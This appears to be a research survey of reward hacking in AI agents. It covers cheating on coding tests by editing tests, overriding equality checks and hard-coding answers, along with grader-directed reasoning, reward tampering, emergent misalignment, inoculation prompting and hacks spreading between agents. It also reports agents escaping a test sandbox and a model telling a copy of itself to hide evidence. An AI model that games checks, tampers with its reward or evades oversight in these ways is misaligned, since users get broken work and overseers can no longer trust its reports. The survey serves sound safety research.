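METR then added an instruction to one of the tasks and ran o3 20 times with each wording. Three of the wordings told o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. According to figures reproduced by MIRI, o3 still planned to cheat in 80% to 95% of these runs. A fourth wording presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. The difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, which is too small to establish which wording works best,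 but the results do show that o3's cheating on this task was not simply a result of unclear instructions.

The scientific scenario was somewhat contrived, and METR acknowledges that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. Participants had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

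o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR's interpretation is that it had learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over, which leaves open whether it was aiming at reward.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues studied what agents do when they cannot pass the tests honestly. They used short coding problems from LiveCodeBench and software repairs from SWE-bench. In the one-off version of each task, a single test requires a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the conflicting version, the wrong test appears alongside the correct one, so no ordinary program can satisfy both. The researchers told agents not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

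GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. Agents used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They wrote special cases for the inputs in the tests.
- They changed the meaning of "equals", so that any comparison with their answer came out true.
- They kept count of how often a test had called the program, and gave a different answer each time.

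Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods fairly often.

The wording of the instructions mattered far more here than in METR's study. On LiveCodeBench problems whose tests conflicted with the description, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with looser wordings. The strictest wording reduced this to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. One of the looser wordings required a program that followed the description and passed all the tests, which was impossible, so a high rate with that wording is weak evidence that the model would defy a clear request. But the rate was also above 85% when the instructions did not require the agent to pass the tests.

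Agents in the main experiment also had to keep submitting programs even after reporting a faulty test. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The change was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Much of the cheating by OpenAI's models therefore seems to have depended on the lack of an acceptable alternative.

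Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but made agents worse at ordinary tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the tests read-only avoided this drop in performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special cases for them.

### Shortcuts beside an honest route

An agent's cheating reveals more about its tendencies when it could have done the task honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with both an honest solution and a shortcut. One task is to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps by the honest method. In one run, o3 found a file used by the grader that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps.

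Some of these cases are debatable. Nobody had told o3 to leave that file alone, and an engineer who found an index beside a huge log might sensibly use it. A clearer case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had to train a prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the model, and submitted an empty file in place of the model, along with invented results.

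Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. Thaman then made the environment harder to exploit, for instance by limiting access to files and protecting the grader. Across all the models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before and 82.8% after), so many of the shortcuts were unnecessary for success.

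Thaman also lengthened the median honest solution from 12 steps to 23 while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. Every model then cheated more often, with the rate rising from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across models supports the idea that agents cheat more when honest work is harder. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore limited evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

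*BAITBENCH* (2026) reports much higher rates with a similar approach. Its tasks ask agents to build prediction models from artificial data that contain a planted shortcut. Judges classified 57.1% of the runs by seven leading agents as cheating. Instructions that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. *BAITBENCH* describes the rate as a lower bound on how often agents will take such shortcuts when they are available. Many ordinary tasks offer no such obvious shortcut, so the result does not imply that agents cheat in at least half of ordinary tasks.

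### What reasoning training adds

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to work through problems in writing before they answer. This training could increase cheating if it rewards exploits or makes models more persistent in seeking high scores.

Thaman compared two models with the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitation, had a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning from the base model. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks. But the comparison is observational, since the models' later training also differed in other ways.

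There is also reason for some caution about the exact figures. Thaman describes ten instances of each family, with six scored steps per instance. One case in 60 steps would be 1.7%, yet the rates given for V3 in individual families are between 0.4% and 0.8%. The difference between the two models is large enough that this discrepancy probably does not change the conclusion.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) make a broader comparison using eight settings they built, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating its work, but it can raise its average rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. In another, the agent has to summarise several articles, but one file is empty. A program checks only the format of the answers, so an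 invented summary passes.

They compared four pairs of open models before and after reasoning training. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its original value. The smallest rise was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned to imitate written reasoning. On average, the rate rose by 43% in the settings without programming and by 301%, to about four times its original value, in those with programming.

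Together, the two studies make it likely that reasoning training increases cheating, especially on code. But some of the increase may come from greater skill. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

Letting models reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at two levels of effort cheated more at the higher level, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Telling a model not to use the particular exploit reduced cheating in nearly every case, but a designer would have to know the exploit beforehand to write such an instruction.

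### Do abler models cheat more?

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found the opposite. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. For a database, the visible tests check each feature separately, while the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. The measure of cheating is

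gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but the gaps were larger for weaker models and on longer tasks. For each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. An agent that honestly tries to build a database may write features that work separately but fail together. It would then have a large gap through lack of skill rather than gaming, so weaker models would have larger gaps even if no model ever cheated. Zhao and colleagues correctly argue that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests, since the hidden ones add no new requirements, but an honest but failed attempt would not. Some of their cases are clearly gaming, including a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that stored the answers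 to the tests.

*ImpossibleBench* has the opposite bias. It counts only successful cheating, so a weak model that tries and fails to fool the tests scores better than a strong model that succeeds.

Thaman recorded success and cheating separately, which avoids some of this difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never cheated, while o3 completed 87.9% and cheated in 11.8% of its attempts. Models of nearly equal ability can therefore cheat at very different rates, which suggests that how developers train a model matters more than its ability alone.

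Cheating can also make ability itself hard to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its trial submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. The estimate depended on how METR treated such runs:

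| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completes three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if those runs are left out. A reader can't tell from any of these figures how many of the four tasks the model could have completed honestly. METR does not consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability.

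Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the 11.3-hour estimate is about the same as the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 and lower than the one for Claude Mythos. The model with the highest detected cheating rate was therefore not clearly the most capable.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results that also count against a simple link between ability and cheating. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve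 Higher Scores* are 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Some of the newest models from two leading developers have the lowest cheating rates, which suggests that greater ability does not always lead to more cheating. The most likely explanation is that these developers have trained their models not to cheat, at least in situations like Gray Swan's. But METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could also mean that models had learned to avoid detection, so low rates alone do not show that models behave better. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI had reported cases in which the model told another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

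A model with a low average cheating rate can also still cheat often in a particular scenario. If it cheated in 20% of runs in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others, its average would be 0.8%, the same as if it had cheated in 0.8% of runs in every scenario.

### One model, many rates

It would be a mistake to rank models by combining rates from different studies. The results for o3 show how much the rate depends on the test:

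| Test | o3's rate of cheating |
|---|---|
| METR, all HCAST tasks | 0.7% |
| METR, one RE-Bench task | 100% |
| *ImpossibleBench*, conflicting SWE-bench tasks | 49% |
| The same tasks, with the option of asking for help | 12% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, standard tasks | 11.8% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, harder tasks | 19.6% |

(METR's figures are for a slightly earlier version of o3.)

The studies differ in whether an honest solution exists, how easy the shortcut is to find, and what the instructions forbid. They also measure different things. METR includes failed attempts to cheat, *ImpossibleBench* counts only successful ones, and *SpecBench* measures a gap between two scores, which can arise without cheating. Gray Swan's 62.8% and *BAITBENCH*'s 57.1% are not directly comparable, because the first is a single model's average over 25 scenarios and the second combines seven agents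 on three kinds of planted shortcut.

Comparisons within a study are more useful than comparisons between studies, because the models are given the same tasks and judged by the same definition of cheating. Even then, small differences can be due to chance, and a model may do well because its developer trained it on similar tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to reduce the risk of such training.

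### Cheating in ordinary use

Most of these studies used tasks designed to elicit cheating, so they do not show how often people encounter it in ordinary work. But Zhong and colleagues quote a developer who complained that an assistant had deleted a test file instead of fixing the fault. The forum post *Your AIs Don't Do What You Want* reports a collection of more than three thousand examples from everyday use, ranging from minor inconveniences to losses of thousands of dollars.

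The collection shows that the problem occurs outside laboratories. Like the collections of specification gaming in older systems, it cannot show how often the problem occurs. It also leaves out cheating that nobody noticed. In 2025, METR considered the cheating it had seen relatively harmless, largely because the resulting programs failed in obvious ways and the agents openly described what they had done.

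IT之家's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of answers. METR investigated in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

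## What a system learns when exploits are rewarded

o3 may have cheated in METR's tests because it had learned particular tricks in training, or because it had learned to aim at whatever a grader scores highly. A model that has only learned tricks should cheat mainly where those tricks apply. A model that aims at the score might also lie or break a promise if it expected a grader to reward that.

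### Does reward become the goal?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that mainly care about reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward. A cleaning robot of this kind would rather have a point and a dirty floor than a clean floor and no point. Applied to that robot, his argument runs as follows:

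1. Reward changes an agent only by making certain actions more likely in certain situations.
2. While the robot picks up dirt, its network mostly processes information about dirt. Reward therefore strengthens computations about dirt, and does not by itself create any computation about reward.
3. The robot comes to pursue clean floors, or something else that went along with reward, before it understands where reward comes from.
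4. Once it does understand, it can foresee that pressing its own reward button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning floors. A robot that pursues clean floors therefore has a reason not to press it.

The essay originally claimed that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022, Turner withdrew this claim because it isn't true in general, and replaced it with the weaker one in step 1. Step 2 now depends on his view that training builds most easily on what a network already does, which is plausible but unproven.

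Training keeps whatever earns more reward, but Turner argues that this does not favour agents that seek reward over agents that seek something that always accompanies it. If the goal is the only red object in every level, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes but did not produce creatures that aim to spread their genes. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs assume more exploration than any real agent could survive.

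This reply works when the reward always matches the task. Suppose instead that a coding agent trains on 1,000 tasks, and in 50 of them the tests contradict what the user asked for. An agent that always does what the user asked passes 950 tasks, while one that works out what the tests check and supplies it passes all 1,000, so training favours paying attention to the tests. Even then, the agent does not necessarily value reward for its own sake.

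Turner also names two conditions under which his conclusion is less secure. He had not analysed language models that learn from text before reinforcement learning. He also allows that training on many different tasks could favour thinking about reward, because it would help in all of them, while skill at mazes helps only in mazes. Both conditions hold for today's leading models. Developers first train them on text that includes a great deal about tests and grading, then use reinforcement learning on thousands of unrelated tasks.

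### Models that reason about their graders

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the opposing case in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They argue that predicting what the grader will reward is a general strategy that works in almost every training environment, so longer training gives a model more chances to discover and rely on it. A model that understands its situation better can discover it sooner.

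They also point out that varying the environment, the usual remedy for goal misgeneralization, may fail here. Moving the coin in CoinRun revealed that the agent had learned to run right rather than to get the coin. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward earns full reward in every new environment, because the grader still determines the reward.

Some models reason this way without prompting. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a late checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved partway through training) was asked to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. In tests the researchers designed to elicit such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of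 Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt never mentioned grading.

The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes the same change as it appears in systems' behavior. Older systems mostly found exploits through random exploration, while newer ones often work out how they will be evaluated. For instance, when Palisade Research told models to beat a powerful chess program, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced their opponent with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position.

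These cases show that models can reason about graders, but a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what it then does. A belief about the grader could also influence a model without appearing in that reasoning.

### Hacking, seeking and tampering

People often use "reward hacking" to also mean reward tampering and reward-seeking, but the three can occur separately. A reward-seeking system chooses its behaviour according to what it predicts its grader will reward.

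| Case | Hacking | Seeking | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon for points | Yes | No | No |
| A model keeps a promise only because it thinks the grader rewards honesty | No | Yes | No |
| An agent finds a test with a wrong price, corrects it and tells the company | No | No | Yes |

The boat had no concept of a grader and did not tamper with the scoring. The model that keeps its promise does what its designers want, but for a reason they would object to. In the last case, a correct program cannot pass until the agent changes the test, so the change raises the agent's score. But the change also helps the company, and the agent may have made it simply because the price list was clear.

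Calling that last case "tampering" stretches the word, which usually implies that whoever made the change had no right to. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) treats tampering as a form of specification gaming, and most known examples of tampering do fit that description. GenProg deleted the files that held the correct answers, which was both hacking and tampering. It could not have been reward-seeking, because an evolutionary search has no beliefs about graders.

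Reward-seeking is also broader than what Turner argued against. A model might satisfy its grader because it values approval, or to avoid retraining and protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, but only the model that values approval for its own sake resembles Turner's reward optimizer. Turner could therefore be right about what reinforcement learning makes a model value even if reward-seeking is common.

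### The grader gap

When a grader rewards exactly what the designers want, a model that seeks reward behaves the same way as a model with the intended goal. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader and measured how its behaviour changed.

Stating the grader's preference in a prompt works badly because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described the preference as a fact. The documents never showed an AI acting on the preference, so a model could not learn the behaviour by imitation.

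A single implanted belief is still ambiguous. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and adopts it, it may have inferred that users like it too. Højmark and colleagues saw such inferences in early trials. They therefore made two copies of each model and gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another authority D, such as the developer, prefers the alternative, ¬f. The other copy learned the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the measure as

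grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f)

where rate_f is how often the model's output shows f. Suppose f is building a list in one compact expression and ¬f is building it with a loop. If the copy whose grader likes compact expressions uses them 80% of the time and the other copy uses them 30% of the time, the gap is 50 points. A model that sided with the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero.

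A rate that starts at 95% can rise by only five percentage points, so the researchers use log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of rates when they compare averages. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 90% counts the same as a rise from 90% to about 98.8%, because each multiplies the odds by nine.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from one capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. Using three coding style choices, they set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints in all three pairings. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

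Coding style is harmless, so they also tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
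| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reversing the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before, probably because they discussed honesty so much, so the gaps between the two sets are more informative than the individual rates.

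### Does the gap measure what it claims to?

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users appeared to slightly favour the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that copy, since the original model already leaned towards the grader, but the method still gave an unexpected answer.

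Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to pass coding tests by altering them. After this training, the average gap on short Python tasks rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b learned the hacking more deeply. The implanted documents concerned coding style and never mentioned the exploits, so a memorised trick alone would not explain the increase.

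This check is encouraging but somewhat indirect. Højmark and colleagues stress that a model can hack from narrow habit without reasoning about its grader, so nobody knew beforehand how large the gaps should be. The copies trained to please a known authority provide a cleaner test, though their training was short and may have taught them only a surface pattern.

The method has other limits:

- It needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean that the documents failed to take hold.
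- Training on the documents may alter a model in ways that nobody intended.
- A more capable model might notice that someone had implanted the belief.
- The tasks were mostly short, and the trend comes from a single training run.
- The authorities did not include everything that might guide a model, such as OpenAI's published principles.

The results do not refute Turner's account of what reward does to a network, because none of the tests offered the choice in his definition and he expected agents to have some weaker motives connected with reward. But his second step looks doubtful for language models, which already have a concept of grading that training can strengthen. The grader's supposed preference also had a substantial influence on the late checkpoint's decisions about honesty.

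### From flattery to tampering

If training can teach a model to attend to its grader, rewarding a small exploit might encourage larger ones. Denison and colleagues ran an early test of this in *Sycophancy to subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks it could game, first by agreeing with a user's politics and, in a later task, by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. Finally, they gave it access to a copy of its own reward code, which it had never been trained to change.

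The model changed its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference. Training the model not to flatter reduced tampering substantially but did not eliminate it, and general harmlessness training made little difference.

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was very artificial. The tasks were designed to reward dishonesty, the prompts told the model it was in training, and the model had a private space for planning. The experiment shows that gaming can spread to tampering, but the low rate of tampering gives little reason to think it usually does.

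Emergent misalignment occurs when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists two studies that found the same effect after training on reward hacks.

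*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) uses single-prompt tasks that openly describe a flawed grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting phrases like "grateful". This makes the exploit easy to find, but using it is somewhat different from ordinary cheating, because a writer who knows how the note will be scored and pads it accordingly could reasonably think the user wants that.

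MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) came closer to real training by using reinforcement learning in the kind of environment that Anthropic uses for its own models. After the models had learned to hack, the researchers gave them ordinary safety training from human feedback. Dubiński and colleagues report that misconduct then disappeared from tests that resembled chat, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. For example, a model that had sabotaged its task in 20% of runs might still do so in 14%, which a developer who tested only chat behaviour would have missed.

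This study's set-up was also partly artificial. The researchers told the model about particular exploits, either in the prompt or through invented documents, so the study does not show how often a model would find them unaided. It is better evidence of what happens once a model has found them.

### Permission during training

Learning to cheat on a test can make a model behave worse in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. A model that learns to cheat may then become more like the sort of character who cheats.

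Inoculation prompting is meant to break that association. During training, developers add an instruction that allows or even requests the exploit, and they remove it when they deploy the model. The model may still exploit the task in training, but it no longer disobeys anyone by doing so.

Permitting the exploit in the prompt might limit the damage when a model learns by imitating examples of it. Suppose the model would ordinarily produce the exploit with probability 0.01, but with probability 0.6 when the prompt allows it. With permission, the loss on such an example, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, falls from 4.6 to 0.5. The slope of the loss with respect to the exploit's log-odds shrinks in size from 0.99 to 0.4. Because the permission already accounts for much of the behaviour, training may change the model's general character less.

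An earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. These models behaved normally on the standard test questions, so the harm seems to depend on what the code implies about the assistant as well as on the code.

Dubiński and colleagues report, citing MacDiarmid and colleagues, that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

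A model can learn a rewarded exploit even when its instructions forbid it. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, rewarded four small open models for passing tests that the models could fool, and varied the instructions from requesting hacks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. A model that learns to hack under a prohibition also learns to break an explicit rule, which it would not learn if the hack were permitted.

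### When the suppressed behaviour returns

A model trained with an inoculation prompt could learn to associate the bad behaviour with certain wording, instead of learning that the behaviour was harmless. Dubiński and colleagues found that this often happens, and call the result conditional misalignment. The model passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles those used in training.

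They first returned to the models trained to write insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained this way almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when they wrapped the same questions in a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For a version trained on secure code, the rate stayed near zero in both conditions.

Next, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The trained model behaved much better when tested without that instruction, but innocent instructions, including one to be "maximally truth-seeking", made it misaligned again. The same innocent instructions did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

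Their most extreme result comes from examples that teach a model to answer personal questions as Hitler would when a prompt uses a distinctive format. Without inoculation, models shown this format gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers. The researchers inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Seven of them then gave that name at most 1% of the time when the instruction was absent. When it was present, the rate in the nine successfully inoculated models was close to 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the persona. Results varied greatly between training runs, and another inoculation prompt worked much better.

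These experiments are small and use imitation, which may make the problem look worse than it is in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences by training models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to other questions when the inoculation prompt was present.

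| Model | Training answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, without reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, with its reasoning | 3.1% |

Both changes helped these models, though learning from its own answers did not help a third model, Qwen3-32B. This may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's results. Anthropic's tests also left out the inoculation prompt, so they would not have shown whether it brings the behaviour back. None of these studies measured conditional misalignment after full reinforcement learning, so the 75 to 90% reduction may not apply to prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt.

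Two papers from autumn 2026 examine which prompts risk bringing back behaviour that inoculation prompting had suppressed. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the activity that prompts produce inside the network. The closer this activity was to that of the inoculation context, the more strongly the suppressed behaviour returned. Similarity of activity predicted this effect better than similarity of wording. This could help developers choose prompts for testing, if they have access to the network and know which inoculation it received.

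*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the idea earlier in training, using an invented word to mark the unsafe setting. Every tested prompt containing the word increased misalignment. Negated prompts and prompts that replaced the word with an English synonym often increased it too.

The same weakness affects other remedies, such as mixing good data with the bad. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers. The model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the instructions asked for answers in a format that resembled code. Real training data probably contain a few exploitable tasks among many sound ones, so this failure is more likely to happen by accident than one caused by a badly chosen inoculation prompt.

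### Good character and a bad reward

Developers might hope to prevent this by first teaching a model good values. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b. They wrote a constitution of five rules, including one never to game an evaluation, and taught it to the model through documents, demonstrations and reinforcement learning with a judge. Two of the rules were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, so it was easy to check whether the training had worked. The model rarely followed these two before training and almost always did afterwards.

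The researchers then rewarded the models in coding environments that allowed cheating. They measured the effect on tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, which a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. Without the constitution, the hacking rate on short problems rose from 3% to 38%. Models with the constitution learned to hack too, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following it on other prompts. Including reasons for the constitution's rules made little difference.

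The models with a constitution still hacked less than those without one on prompts from *School of Reward Hacks*, which look quite unlike the coding environments. The training may therefore have limited the spread of hacking, although it did not prevent hacking where the reward favoured it.

A related experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style. After 60 training steps, models with the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the model without it. By 120 steps, the two rates were about the same. The constitution had a clearer effect on how the models justified their harmful answers. Models with the constitution argued in 92% of these answers that their rules did not apply, for example because a weapon was small, compared with 34% for the model without it.

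The experiment used one small model and a constitution partly about cheese, so it can't show how a leading developer's character training would fare. It also rewarded the bad behaviour persistently, while a developer would presumably try to repair a faulty grader. The result is still evidence against relying on good values to protect a model from a reward that contradicts them.

### Exploits passed between agents

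An exploit can also spread without further training, because agents increasingly read and reuse each other's code. Hu and colleagues trained small open models to fool a weak coding test and used two of them as sources. Other agents without this training saw several of a source's passing programs from different tasks, then wrote their own. The researchers counted a program as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one.

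One source's exploit looked like ordinary testing equipment, while the other's looked out of place. The table shows how often agents submitted hacks after seeing ten programs.

| Agent that saw the programs | Exploit that looked ordinary | Exploit that looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
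| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The rates were near zero when the sources had received only the documents about the tests, or only the reinforcement learning, so the agents were not simply hacking on their own initiative. Most of the other open models rarely copied the exploits, perhaps because they could not make them work. That explanation is unlikely for GPT-5.5, so ability alone does not determine whether an agent copies a hack.

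Copying a program is weak evidence of a bad motive. An agent may mistake an exploit for a normal part of the project, which would explain why the exploit that looked ordinary spread more. The agents' parameters also did not change, so the experiment shows that a technique can spread but provides little evidence about whether reward-seeking can.

On hard tasks, hacks sometimes persisted along a chain of agents after the original source had left. Suppose 1% of the shared programs are hacks and each agent reads five programs, so about 5% of agents see a hack. If a fifth of those agents copy it successfully, hacks make up 1% of all attempts. When honest attempts nearly always pass, hacks also make up about 1% of the passing programs. When only half of honest attempts pass, that share roughly doubles to 2% and the next agents see twice as many hacks, so hacks become more common on tasks where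 honest attempts often fail.

Gemini 3.1 Pro showed such growth with the exploit that looked out of place. As the code passed from agent to agent, it also gained more persuasive comments explaining why the exploit belonged there. Systems that assign tasks by past success also made matters worse, since they could favour the agents that hacked. Having an agent review the code reduced hacks in the final programs, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

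## Methods for narrowing the gap, and how well they work

Designers can repair a specification each time a system games it, but only after someone has noticed. Other methods are meant to limit the damage from mistakes that nobody has found. Designers can make the system treat its reward as possibly wrong, improve the checks, or change which actions earn reward when the specification itself may be wrong. They can also vary the training environments, as in CoinRun, or teach the system reasons and general traits when it may learn the wrong rule from a correct specification.

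### The stated reward as evidence

In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. The reward favours speed and dirt paths and discourages driving on grass. Alice doesn't think of lava, and there is none where she tests the robot. When the robot later meets lava, nothing in its reward discourages it from driving in.

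Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants and take into account where she tested it. Her test ground had no lava, so a penalty for lava would not have changed the robot's behaviour there. The missing penalty is therefore no evidence that she considers lava safe.

The method assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the training environment:

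P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

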